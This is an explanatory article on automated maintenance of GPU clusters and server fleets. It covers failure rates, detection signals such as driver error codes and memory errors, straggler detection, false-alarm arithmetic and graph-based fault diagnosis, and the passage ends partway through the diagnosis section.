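# Autonomous maintenance agents for data centres and device fleets

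## What maintenance agents are and how the repair loop works

A maintenance agent is software that detects faults in a large set of computers, called a fleet, and chooses or carries out the repairs. A fleet may be the servers in a data centre or the laptops that a company gives its staff. Some agents follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, some use a model trained on past repairs, and the newest use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. All of them run some version of the same loop. The agent monitors the machines, takes a suspect one out of use, tests it, works out which part is at fault, repairs it or sends a technician, tests again and returns the machine to service. Operators of large data centres have run software of this kind for about twenty years. Faults now do more harm, because one broken machine in a large AI training job can leave thousands of healthy ones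 idle.

### One server through the loop

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many calculations at once, which suits it to training AI models. A node is one server, typically with several GPUs, and a cluster is a group of nodes on a fast shared network. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, each with eight GPUs per node.

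Suppose one of those eight GPUs loses its connection to the rest of its server during a training job on several thousand GPUs. The job stops, because training runs in steps that need every GPU. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others, so that all of them begin the next step with the same version of the model. (On 100,000 GPUs a step takes about 20 seconds, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*.) If one GPU doesn't deliver its results, the others can't continue. The job can't drop the missing GPU either, because the usual communication software fixes the list of members at the start. Every GPU has to stop, reconnect and reload the last checkpoint, a saved state from which the job can restart. The job loses whatever it computed since that checkpoint. Larger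 jobs on Meta's research clusters typically saved once an hour, so they lost about half an hour of work per failure on average.

Machines send out telemetry, a stream of measurements and error messages such as temperatures, fan speeds and memory errors. Health checks use these signals to classify a machine as fit or unfit. A passive check only reads the signals, while an active check runs a workload on the machine and looks at the result. Kokolis and colleagues ran checks on every node every five minutes. If a GPU was unreachable, which counted as a severe fault, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to nodes) immediately removed the node and restarted its jobs. For milder faults, it let the current job finish before removing the node. The general term for this process is cordon and drain. Cordoning a node stops new work from landing on it, and draining it moves existing work off.

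A check can flag healthy items or miss faulty ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the check flags. Silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces wrong results without an error message, lowers recall the most.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the loop at Google. The offline node undergoes many hours of stress tests, which end in a pass or a fail. If it passes, it returns to service. If it fails, it needs a diagnosis, which is difficult because each machine has over 100 field-replaceable units (parts that a technician can swap on site, such as a GPU, a cable or a memory module), with several possible repairs for each. A trained model, also called HardwareDx, predicts which units are faulty. The system then consults a repair plan for that type of part and checks what technicians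 have already tried. For a processor, the plan is to reseat it (take it out and plug it back in), then swap it, then swap the motherboard. Any such action, from a restart to a new part, is called a remediation, and sending the technician or the part is called a dispatch.

Afterwards the node goes back to the stress tests, and the cycle repeats until the node passes. After too many rounds, the case goes to expert technicians. If the diagnosis service fails, the system falls back on hand-written rules. Time to repair is how long the node spends in this loop before it returns to service.

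The training job does not have to wait that long if a spare is available. Salpekar and colleagues held a few GPUs in reserve for this purpose, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes standby machines that have already run their self-checks before a job needs them. The job then resumes within minutes, while the broken node may be out for many hours. Fast detection and removal therefore reduce the job's downtime, while fast repair returns capacity to the fleet. Wen and colleagues somewhat conflate these benefits when they motivate faster repair with the thousands of chips that sit idle behind one failed machine, since with a spare available those chips wait only for the swap.

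### How often a large cluster fails

Wen and colleagues put the mean time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at 15 to 18 minutes. If failures are independent and every GPU is equally prone to them, multiplying by 100,000 gives one failure per GPU every 25,000 to 30,000 hours, or roughly every three years. This count also includes failures in the disks, network links, memory and system software that can stop a job.

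Google's engineers did not measure this figure. They cite two papers from Meta, and the older one, by Kokolis and colleagues, is where the estimate starts. That team had 11 months of records covering 4 million jobs. They took jobs on more than 128 GPUs, counted the failures that they could attribute to the infrastructure, and divided by the number of days that nodes had run. The resulting rate $r_f$ was 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. For a job on $N$ nodes, the mean time to failure is then

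$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{1}{N\, r_f}$$

A job on 131,072 GPUs occupies 16,384 nodes. At the higher rate it would fail about 106 times a day, or once every 0.23 hours (14 minutes). The same formula gives 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. These are projections, because the team validated the formula only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, and a 131,072-GPU job is about 32 times that size. Even within the validated range, the paper gives 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and around 10 hours for jobs on about 4,000, although the formula predicts that the larger jobs would fail four times as often.

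Salpekar and colleagues also give an interval of 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which they call an estimate in their introduction and "production data" a few pages later. They ran a test on 98,000 GPUs, so the figure may well be partly observed. But the rate they report in detail, from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which implies a much longer interval. The fourth rate is from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, during which, according to Wan and colleagues, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. The table puts all four rates on a common scale. Its last two columns are calculated from the measured rates, with eight GPUs per server.

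| Where the rate comes from | Measured rate | One failure per GPU every | One failure in 100,000 GPUs every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 6.50 per 1,000 node-days | 3.4 years | 18 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 2.34 per 1,000 node-days | 9.4 years | 49 minutes |
| Llama 3 training, via Wan and colleagues | 1 per 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs | 5.1 years | 27 minutes |
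| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | 9.5 years | 50 minutes |

So the quoted figure is at the pessimistic end of the averages, but it is not a worst case. Over one year, the rate on Meta's larger research cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, which at 100,000 GPUs would mean a failure every 46 minutes at the lowest rate and every 7 minutes or less at the highest. The assumption that GPUs fail independently and at equal rates is also rough. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 nodes that failed repeatedly ("lemon nodes"), which made up 1.2% of the larger cluster but appeared in 13% of its daily jobs. These data support little more than the claim that failures occur several times a day at 16,000 GPUs and at least hourly at 100,000.

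Frequent failures change how operators run large training jobs. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They split the job into replicas, separate groups of GPUs that each train a copy of the model on different data, so that a failure restarts only one group while the others keep training. By their figures, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

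Checkpoints run into trouble too. A standard approximation, which Kokolis and colleagues use, puts the best interval between saves at $\sqrt{2\,w \times \text{MTTF}}$, where $w$ is the time that one save takes. With five-minute saves and 4,096 GPUs at the higher failure rate, the interval comes out at 66 minutes, close to the hourly habit of their users. With a failure every 18 minutes it shrinks to 13, and a job that spends five minutes on a save every quarter of an hour or so is in poor shape. (The approximation also assumes that failures are rare compared with saves, so by then it is hardly valid.)

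Failures this frequent also make repair time important. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day. If each one sends a node to repair, each day added to the repair time keeps another 80 nodes, or 640 GPUs, out of service.

### From technicians to language models

Wen and colleagues report that engineers and technicians at Google first debugged machines manually, choosing their actions without standard instructions. As the fleet grew, the company standardised those actions and wrote simple rules, which grew into a scoring system with many hundreds of rules. Each new type of machine needed its own set. Google's first trained models did not outperform the rules, but a later model that represents how a machine's parts connect did.

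IBM called the wider idea "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that runs the body without conscious effort. In March 2001 its director of research, Paul Horn, told the National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the industry's biggest problem, and the company began a programme under that name. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) defined a self-healing system as one that detects and isolates a failed component, takes it offline, fixes or isolates it, and brings the repaired part or a replacement back into service without apparent disruption. These are nearly the same steps as the repair loop. Ganek and Corbi argued for autonomic computing partly because operators' own errors caused about 40% of outages. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (IBM Research, 2005) represented the controlling software as a cycle of monitor,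 analyse, plan and execute around a shared store of knowledge, which fits most later agents well enough.

Microsoft had a working system by 2007. Isard's *Autopilot* describes software that managed clusters of up to tens of thousands of ordinary servers for services such as web search. Small programs called watchdogs probed each computer and reported OK, Warning or Error. A single Error moved the computer from Healthy to Failure, and a central component then chose one of four actions: DoNothing, Reboot, ReImage (wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system) or Replace. The choice depended on the error and the computer's recent history. A first minor fault might lead to DoNothing, while repeated faults led to reboots, then a reinstallation and finally replacement. After a repair, the computer entered Probation and became Healthy again only after it had run without errors for long enough.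 Technicians removed dead computers every week or two. The most efficient services needed one operations employee for many thousands of computers, and their operations staff worked office hours.

Autopilot also limited how many machines could be under repair at once, so that one faulty watchdog could not reboot a whole cluster. Engineers now call such a limit a disruption budget, the largest share of a fleet that automation may hold out of service at a time. A related rule, the circuit breaker, halts all automatic repair when too many machines are flagged in a short period.

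Isard said that IBM's ambitions went further than his. Autopilot provided the machinery for repairs, but people still set the policy and its thresholds by hand, although Microsoft had begun to record data in the hope of learning better ones. Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues took up that idea at Microsoft in *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*. They wrote the policy as a function from a machine's state to a repair action ("if rebooted once, reboot") and proposed to refine it from the logs. By 2020, Microsoft's cloud engineers wanted to act before failures occurred. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) complained in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* that operators took fixed actions, and only after a severe symptom had appeared.

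Maintenance systems first used language models to read logs. Wen and colleagues survey work in which one group fine-tuned language models to diagnose faults from long log files, and another combined a language model with other learning methods to repair cloud software. A language-model agent also chooses which command or query to run next, gets the output, and repeats this until it has an answer or has carried out a repair.

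### What "autonomous" can mean

Vendors and researchers use "autonomous" for at least three things that software can do without a person. It can identify the faulty part, choose a remedy without needing approval, and carry out the remedy. A system can do one of these without the others.

HardwareDx diagnoses the fault and the system around it prescribes the repair, but a technician carries it out. Autopilot decided on and performed reboots and reinstallations itself, but depended on people for replacements. IBM's five-level maturity scale, as Ganek and Corbi present it, is based on the same distinctions. At the third level, the system recommends actions, which staff approve and start. At the fourth, it takes the actions itself. Even at the fifth, people set the business policies it follows.

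An agent can also act without a diagnosis. Meta's scheduler takes a node out of service when a check fails, whatever the cause. Wan and colleagues adopt this as a principle at ByteDance. When their software cannot trace a fault to one machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, including healthy ones, because a long search would leave the rest of the job idle.

Agents also differ in whether and when they inform people of an action, and there are four arrangements. Under "ask first", the agent proposes a step and waits for approval. Under "act unless vetoed", it announces the step and goes ahead after a set time if nobody objects. Under "act and report", it takes the step and informs people afterwards. Under "act silently", it informs no one, though a log may still record the step. The third level on IBM's scale is a case of ask first. For the other three, it matters who counts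 as "people", since an agent may inform a cluster's operator but not the owner of the job it interrupted. The first version of Autopilot repaired machines without notifying the applications running on them, and Isard remarked that some of those applications would have benefited from a warning.

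## Detecting a failing machine in a GPU cluster

An agent can use six kinds of signal to detect a failing machine in a GPU cluster: error codes from the GPU driver, memory error counts, temperature and power, link bandwidth, job logs, and the time each training step takes. Each signal misses some faults, and most also change on healthy machines.

### Error codes and memory errors

The driver, the software through which the operating system controls a GPU, writes a numbered code to the system log when something goes wrong. NVIDIA calls these codes Xids, and some of them provide both a rough diagnosis and a remedy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists the Xids that appeared on a training cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs. Xid 79 means that the node can no longer reach the GPU and needs a reboot. Xids 145 and 149 are errors on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs inside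 a node, and require a GPU reset. After Xid 31, a program-level memory fault, restarting the program is enough.

The driver records these codes only once the GPU has halted, according to Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software. The driver also can't detect faults in network cards or optical cables, and a GPU's link to the rest of its server (PCIe) can drop to a lower speed without producing a code. These three problems made up 13% of the total in a breakdown of failures at ByteDance that Lablup reproduces.

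Lablup's own cluster had 17 failure events in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 node-days, which is between the rates of Meta's two research clusters. Counting each affected node separately gives 21 failures. An Xid error code identified the node and the time in only 10 of them. Of the other 11, three were GPU hardware failures without a code, four were slowdowns, and four had no known cause.

Some codes are also hard to interpret. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counts 112 errors on a group of NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with a mean of 4,114 hours between errors, which must be a figure per device because the observations covered less than a year. Seventy of the 112 were Xid 136. NVIDIA's manual had no detailed description of this code, so operators could not tell from it whether to treat the code as a fault, and the study could not establish the code's cause or effect. Without Xid 136, the mean interval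 would be about 11,000 hours. An agent that treats every Xid as a fault would therefore take these machines out of service nearly three times as often as one that ignores Xid 136.

Memory errors give more warning. GPU memory stores extra bits, called an error-correcting code (ECC), that let the hardware repair a single wrong bit. The driver issues no Xid for such a repair. If several bits are wrong, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it, and the driver issues Xid 94. The GPU can also replace a bad row of memory with a spare one, and it counts these replacements. Eight row replacements for uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory trigger a flag that the GPU itself needs replacing.

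One GPU on Lablup's cluster is a reason to be careful with NVIDIA's advice to ignore correctable errors. Its count of rows replaced for correctable errors rose slowly at first, then passed 200 within a week and reached 254. It never had a row replaced for an uncorrectable error, and it never reported an Xid error. The server then stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators swapped it. One case proves little, but it suggests that an agent should track how fast this count rises as well as whether it has crossed a threshold.

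### Temperature, power and links

A GPU lowers its clock frequency when it gets too hot. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes this on an Amazon training cluster with thousands of GPUs. A GPU at 60°C ran at 1.93 GHz, one at 69°C ran at 1.78 GHz, and one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, about 29% below the first. This slowdown doesn't count as an error, so no error code appears. Low power draw is also a warning sign. Nodes that drew 10 to 15% less power than the cluster average did noticeably less useful arithmetic, although their utilisation and clock frequency looked normal.

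A GPU's temperature and power draw depend heavily on what it is doing. It cools down when its job pauses to load data, and it draws less power in a lighter phase of the work. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that readings taken before a fault overlapped substantially with healthy ones in records from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. They therefore compare each GPU with the others in the same server that are running the same task at the same moment, in groups of up to eight. When the whole group cools down together, the workload has probably changed, but a GPU that cools down alone may be faulty.

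Links between machines can degrade without any visible failure. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, normally gives each GPU its own network adapter. If an adapter fails, NCCL sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter and raises no hardware alert. In Liu and colleagues' example, GPU 7's traffic went through GPU 0's adapter, which then carried twice its normal load. Repairing such a path cut the training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. A connectivity test between the nodes would have passed throughout. An agent has to measure bandwidth, or the errors and retransmissions on each adapter. Even then, a drop in bandwidth may only mean that the network is briefly congested.

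### Job logs and step time

When a job crashes, its log usually contains an error message. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) describes a small program that starts a training job, records its output and emails the owner when the job ends, with a probable cause. The program compares the log with 15 text patterns, from the most specific to the most general, and picks the cause from the first match.

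GPUAlert was evaluated by macro-F1, the average F1 score over all the classes of failure. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. GPUAlert scored 0.997 on twelve classes reproduced by injecting faults on a single NVIDIA V100 GPU, and 0.998 on the full set of 474 logs, which includes three classes built from recorded error messages. The same patterns in no particular order scored 0.830, and the program's exit code alone scored 0.133. GPUAlert also classified 23 of 24 logs from public issue trackers correctly, but the sample is so small that the true accuracy could be anywhere from 79 to 100%.

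These scores show that ordered patterns sort program crashes very well, at least when the messages are in a familiar form, but they have little to do with failing machines. The twelve classes include missing files, denied permissions and division by zero, and only one, errors from the GPU's runtime software, comes with a hint that the GPU itself may be at fault. Sorting crashes is still useful to a maintenance agent, because a crashed job is weak evidence that the machine it ran on is faulty. In the ByteDance cluster that Sun and colleagues studied, 46% of maintenance tickets concerned software, 41% hardware and 13% the building or its environment.

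Agarwal and Ekbal limit their claim to jobs on a single GPU or a single node. In a job that spans many nodes, one process may hang or a node may drop out, and the process that GPUAlert monitors may print nothing before it times out. GPUAlert also waits for a job to end, so it cannot detect one that is still running but making no progress.

Step time covers that last case. It is the most general of the six signals, because anything that slows training lengthens the step. But a single bad node lengthens the step for every GPU in the job, so step time alone does not show which node is bad. Lablup's operators had no record of individual steps and found slow nodes only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others.

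### Passive and active checks

Passive checks, which only read these signals, add little enough overhead to run all the time. Lablup, for example, collected about 750 different measurements across its cluster every 30 seconds. But passive checks can miss a broken part that the current job barely uses, because the fault may not change any reading.

Active checks run their own workload, so they can exercise every part of the machine and compare the result with a standard, but the machine does no useful work while they run. The two common checks are the burn-in test, which runs heavy calculations to expose defective or overheating chips, and the NCCL test, which checks communication between GPUs. Liu and colleagues found that faulty nodes often passed both. Burn-in tests are short and put little strain on the links between GPUs. NCCL tests typically last a few seconds, and the NCCL library may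 reroute traffic around a bad adapter during the test, as it does during training.

### Stragglers, and how Guard finds them

A straggler is a machine that still works but holds up the rest of the job. Lablup cites two production studies with different findings on the usual cause. Wu and colleagues found stragglers in 59% of large training jobs, which finished 35% later on average, and treated them as components that had slowed down. Lin and colleagues found them in 42.5% of jobs, wasting 10.4% of all GPU hours, but mostly blamed software problems, such as an uneven division of work between GPUs. If Lin and colleagues' finding holds for most clusters, an agent that removes a node whenever a job slows down will mostly remove healthy nodes.

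Guard, the system at Amazon, is designed to distinguish a slow node from a slow job. It relies mainly on step time and uses hardware measurements as supporting evidence. It tracks temperature, utilisation, clock frequency and power draw for each GPU, and errors, transmission rate and whether the adapter is up for each network adapter.

The method compares each node's readings with those of the other nodes in the same job, rather than with fixed limits, and flags a node only if several of its measurements keep deviating from the others' over consecutive periods. A change in the workload affects all the nodes together, so none of them stands out, but a fault that all the nodes share is missed for the same reason. For example, Liu and colleagues report that poor processor settings can cut training speed by up to 15%, which the comparison won't reveal if every node has the same settings.

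What happens to a suspect node depends on how much it slows the job:

- If training is no slower, the node stays in the job and Guard monitors it more closely.
- If training is about 10% slower, Guard waits until the next checkpoint before it acts.
- If training is at least 20% slower or has stalled, Guard restarts the job at once with a replacement node.

A node that leaves the job goes through a "node sweep", an active check that takes one to two hours. The first part measures how fast each GPU calculates over a sustained period and how fast each pair of GPUs in the node can exchange data. The second part runs a communication-heavy workload across nodes. The engineers tried groups of two, four and eight nodes and found two were enough to expose most bad links. A node must pass both parts to return to service.

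Nodes that fail go to triage. If a node shows no error that a repair could address, the operators replace it early. If it shows GPU or network errors, they try increasingly drastic recovery steps, with a health check after each, and replace the node if the errors persist. People are still involved at one point, when a node enters triage three times within a week and someone marks it for replacement without further recovery attempts.

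Liu and colleagues report results for four combinations of checks. "Utilisation" in the table means the share of the hardware's theoretical arithmetic capacity that training used.

| Checks in use | Mean time to failure | Time that people spent | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-in and NCCL tests | 6.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 5% |
| The same, with node sweep | 8.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 10% |
| The same, with online monitoring | 9.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 14% |
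| The same, with an enhanced sweep | 16.7 hours | 0.5 hours | 17% |

(The paper calls the third column both an "interval" and a "time" for human intervention. Only "time" makes sense of a fall that it presents as an improvement.)

The average step also fell from 17 to 10 seconds, and the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%. These large effects come from one operator's production jobs over several months, without error margins or a control group of nodes without Guard, so other improvements to the training software may account for part of them. The starting utilisation of 5% also suggests that much was wrong with the cluster, and a better-run one would presumably gain less. Still, faster software alone would not easily explain the drop in variation, because it would not make runs more alike.

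### Silent data corruption

A GPU with a defect in one of its arithmetic units can produce a wrong number while running at full speed and a normal temperature, without the driver issuing an error code. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the number was already wrong when it was stored. During training, the wrong number enters the results that the GPUs exchange after each step, so it soon affects every copy of the model. A large error may visibly wreck the training run, while a small one may only make the model slightly worse.

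Even the visible case is easy to misread. One of GPUAlert's patterns matches a loss (the measure of the model's error during training) that has become "not a number", which can result from a corrupted calculation. The accompanying hint is to check the learning rate and gradient clipping. These training settings are plausible causes, but if the hardware is at fault, the owner will keep adjusting them while the defective GPU stays in service.

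The most direct check is to run a fixed calculation with a known answer on every GPU and compare the outputs bit by bit. An operator can also run it on just two machines and look for a difference. The machines cannot do other work during the test, and the test may miss a defect that appears only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures.

Guard's sweep measures how fast a GPU calculates, so a GPU that gives wrong results at full speed would pass. Burn-in tests are better suited to this problem because they mainly check that arithmetic is correct, though Liu and colleagues criticise them for giving less attention to sustained speed. Guard keeps them alongside the sweep, which seems wise. The paper mentions silent data corruption only to say that better diagnostics on the chips have reduced it, and its error rates are for slow nodes. ByteDance's practice of removing a whole group of suspect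 machines at least avoids the need to identify the faulty one first.

### Predicting a failure

An agent that detected faults in advance could move a job before anything broke. Lablup looked for early signs in the ten failures that had an Xid, comparing each faulty node with the other 59 in the job. No single measurement stood out consistently, even between two failures of the same kind on the same node. The clearest deviations in the published examples coincide with the Xid. In one, the number of interrupts that the node's processor handled every 30 seconds fell from about 300,000 to between 70,000 and 100,000 as the GPU disconnected. Deviations like this help an agent find the faulty node among 60, but they give no advance warning.

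Sun and colleagues had more success with Falcon, a system with a separate model for each type of fault. Each model estimates the probability that a maintenance ticket for that fault will follow within six hours. Falcon issues an alert only if enough of the latest estimates exceed a threshold, and then suppresses repeats for a while. An alert counts as correct if the ticket follows within 48 hours, the period in which ByteDance's operators could still act on it.

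The table shows the results on data from a later period than the training data. The paper reports only fractions, so the counts here are the smallest whole numbers that match those fractions.

| Fault | Recall | Precision | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature too high | 80% (12 of 15) | 63% (12 of 19) | 23 hours |
| Failed replacement of a memory row | 42% (11 of 26) | 61% (11 of 18) | 22 hours |
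| Unknown power error | 70% (7 of 10) | 22% (7 of 32) | 36 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 33% (2 of 6) | 67% (2 of 3) | 17 hours |

Falcon had a higher F1 score than four alternative methods on every fault. But the counts are very small, and the 67% in the last row is based on three alerts. The warning times cover only the failures that Falcon caught. It gave no valid warning for more than half of the memory-row failures.

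ByteDance then ran a version of Falcon for that one fault, tuned to avoid false alarms, on more than 10,000 GPUs for a month. After each alert, operators moved the work off the suspect server and tested it. Engineers confirmed 40 of 50 alerts, a precision of 80%. With only 50 alerts, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%. The company keeps the total number of such failures confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the recall, which is the share of that month's failures that Falcon caught.

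### What NVIDIA collects

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in all of these clusters, now sells or gives away its own monitoring tools. Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, uses a small program on each server to send readings to a service that NVIDIA runs (NVIDIA, 2026). The readings cover power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of the links, and ECC and Xid errors. The service also checks whether drivers and firmware match across the fleet and whether anyone has tampered with the firmware.

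NVIDIA aims to catch parts before they fail, and its documentation promises "predictive failure signals". According to Converge Digest, the program on the server only reads data and does not change the machine's configuration. NVIDIA calls it an "agent", but it neither chooses nor carries out repairs. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an earlier version could not disable a GPU either, a choice NVIDIA made to calm fears of a remote kill switch.

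NVIDIA announced Minerva on 22 October 2026. According to the company's account, reported by Rojas (2026) in *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, it combines readings from GPUs, networks, storage and schedulers with information about the jobs. It uses these to map which job depends on which switch, cable and GPU, so that an operator can trace a slow job to a component. Its machine-learning models learn normal behaviour, flag departures from it and predict "emerging failures". When one fault sets off many alerts, Minerva groups them into a single incident with a likely cause.

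The map addresses a weakness of the signals above, which mostly describe one machine at a time. Rojas gives no precision, recall or warning time for the predictions, and the evidence from customers is a favourable quotation from the cloud company IREN, which already runs the system. NVIDIA lists version 1.0.0 as a pre-release beta for a limited group of customers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (2026).

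### Why most flags can be false

Precision depends on how rare faults are as well as on how good the check is. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a fleet has 10,000 nodes, of which 10 are faulty. A check has 95% recall and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of healthy nodes. It flags 9.5 faulty nodes on average, and also 0.5% of the 9,990 healthy ones, which is about 50. Its precision is

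$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 50} \approx 16\%$$

So five flags out of six are false, although the check is right about 99.5% of the healthy machines.

Suppose next that the agent acts only if a second check of the same quality also flags the node, and that the two checks' errors are independent. Both checks flag a faulty node with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so they catch about 9 of the 10. Both flag a healthy node with a probability of 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, which gives about 0.25 false flags across the fleet. Precision rises to about 97%, but the agent misses, on average, about half a faulty node more than it would with one check.

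Almost all of this gain comes from the assumption of independence. Let $c$ be the probability that the second check wrongly flags a healthy node that the first has already wrongly flagged. Precision is then about $9/(9 + 50c)$. (This leaves the detection of faulty nodes independent, for simplicity.)

| How often the second check repeats a false alarm | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 0.25 | 97% |
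| 10% | 5 | 64% |
| 50% | 25 | 27% |
| 100% (same cause every time) | 50 | 15% |

If both checks read the same broken temperature sensor, or depend on the same driver that misreports errors, the second repeats the first's mistake. Precision is then slightly worse than with one check, because the pair still misses a few more faulty nodes. Even a 10% overlap produces twenty times as many false flags as full independence. A driver bug introduced by an update can also affect far more than 50 healthy nodes at once.

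Guard, Lablup's monitoring and Fleet Intelligence all take GPU readings from an NVIDIA tool called DCGM, so an operator who required two of them to agree would often be checking the same reading twice. Pairing a sensor reading with a timed workload is better, because a slow calculation takes longer whatever the sensor shows. The two checks still share a driver, so they aren't fully independent.

Guard's precision depends heavily on the share of nodes that are faulty. On 1,000 healthy and 1,000 faulty samples, Liu and colleagues counted 124 false alarms and 78 misses, so 88% of the flags were correct. The paper doesn't explain how the engineers chose the samples. In the illustrative fleet, the same error rates would produce about 9 true flags and 1,239 false ones, a precision below 1%. Such rates are workable only if most of the nodes being checked are already under suspicion. Liu and colleagues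 cite these rates as the reason the early steps of triage are light and reversible. This limits the harm from false alarms, but they acknowledge that some healthy nodes are still repaired needlessly or even replaced.

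## Finding the faulty part

After a node fails its stress tests, the agent has to work out which of the node's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. A wrong guess wastes hours even if swapping the part takes minutes, because the node has to repeat the tests before anyone knows the repair didn't work.

### One fault, many alarms

Suppose a server with eight GPUs reports two of them missing. It would be quite a coincidence if both were broken. GPUs connect to the processor through PCIe chains of parts such as switches, adapters and cables, and one chain can serve several GPUs. If the two missing GPUs share a chain, a single broken switch would explain both losses, and replacing the GPUs would remove two expensive, healthy parts without fixing the fault. If they are on different chains, the fault is more likely to be in the GPUs themselves or in the backplane, the board that connects them.

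One fault often raises several alarms. On Meta's two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that 43% and 63% of PCIe errors coincided with Xid 79, the code for an unreachable GPU. In 21% and 49% of cases, the server's management hardware raised a third alarm. The part that reports a problem may also be healthy. When a GPU has waited several minutes for data from the others, its communication library reports a timeout, but the fault may lie with a different GPU that got stuck. Kokolis and colleagues say that blaming the wrong component is a common error, and they recommend differential diagnosis, in which operators use many indicators together to rule out causes until few are left.

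Diagnosis can pick the wrong server, so that the search for a faulty part takes place in a healthy machine. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator of failures and repairs in AI clusters, includes a setting for how often this happens.

### Rules and badness scores

Google's older system, which still runs alongside the new one, uses what Wen and colleagues call a badness model. Each part has several failure modes, such as "thermal" or "connectivity", each with a score. A rule matches a test and a symptom, and adds a number to one or more of these scores. If a GPU is too hot, for example, a rule may add 0.9 to its thermal score. A passed test can lower a score. The system adds up the contributions and picks the part and failure mode with the highest total. It then looks up the repair plan for that mode and skips actions technicians have already tried.

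The engineers refined the rules over time. Some rules can count only once per device in each round, so a test that reports the same problem in a loop doesn't inflate the score. Others trigger a repair directly when they detect an unambiguous signal, whatever the totals.

A simple rule would blame both missing GPUs. Engineers could write a compound rule for GPUs that share a chain, but eight GPUs form 28 pairs, and which pairs share a chain depends on the layout of the server model. Someone also has to notice the pattern before writing the rule. Wen and colleagues report that changing a rule is easy, but working out which to add takes a lot of engineering time.

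Rules also work poorly when two symptoms have one cause. Google had one rule that sent technicians to the memory modules when these produced too many errors, and another that sent them to the PCIe chain when it was slow. Each rule worked well alone, but on machines with both symptoms, both fired, so technicians either swapped parts needlessly or spent a round of repairs on the PCIe chain first. Faulty memory modules with reduced capacity turned out to be throttling the bandwidth, which caused the PCIe errors.

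This work begins again with each new type of machine. Facebook (2020) reported that after new hardware arrived in its data centres, and before new rules were written, technicians received repair tickets with no suggested action or with one that didn't work. The company trained a model on past repairs to suggest actions instead. It set a separate confidence threshold for each action, based on the cost of a wrong suggestion and the benefit of a right one, so the model could suggest a reboot at a lower confidence than a physical repair.

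### The machine as a graph

HardwareDx also learns from past repairs, but it takes the machine's wiring into account. Google has run it for six months on more than 50 clusters with six types of AI chip. *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026) describes it as more an aid that helps technicians find the right part first than a repair robot, and adds that Google doesn't sell it to customers.

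The model represents each machine as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Every part has a point, and so do subcomponents such as GPU ports. Links between these points follow the physical connections. Each sensor reading, error or failed test also has a point, linked to the part that produced it. Signals that don't come from a particular part are linked to a point called "software". The median graph for an H100 machine has 1,613 points.

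The model then turns every point into a vector, a list of numbers of the same length. Small neural networks do this for measurements such as fan speed. For text, Google uses a language model called Gecko, which gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. This helps when the wording changes. After an update, the symptom "gpu-pcie-bus-error" became "nvfdpilot-gpu-pcie-bus-error", which a simple lookup table would treat as new. Gecko's vectors for the two names had a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Gecko only produces vectors here, whereas some agents use a language model to investigate and choose commands.

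Next comes message passing. In each round, every point updates its vector using those of its neighbours. In simplified form,

$$h_i' = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector of neighbour $j$, $W$ is a table of learned weights, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much each neighbour counts. The model calculates these from the vectors themselves, so a neighbour with a relevant error can count for more than one without.

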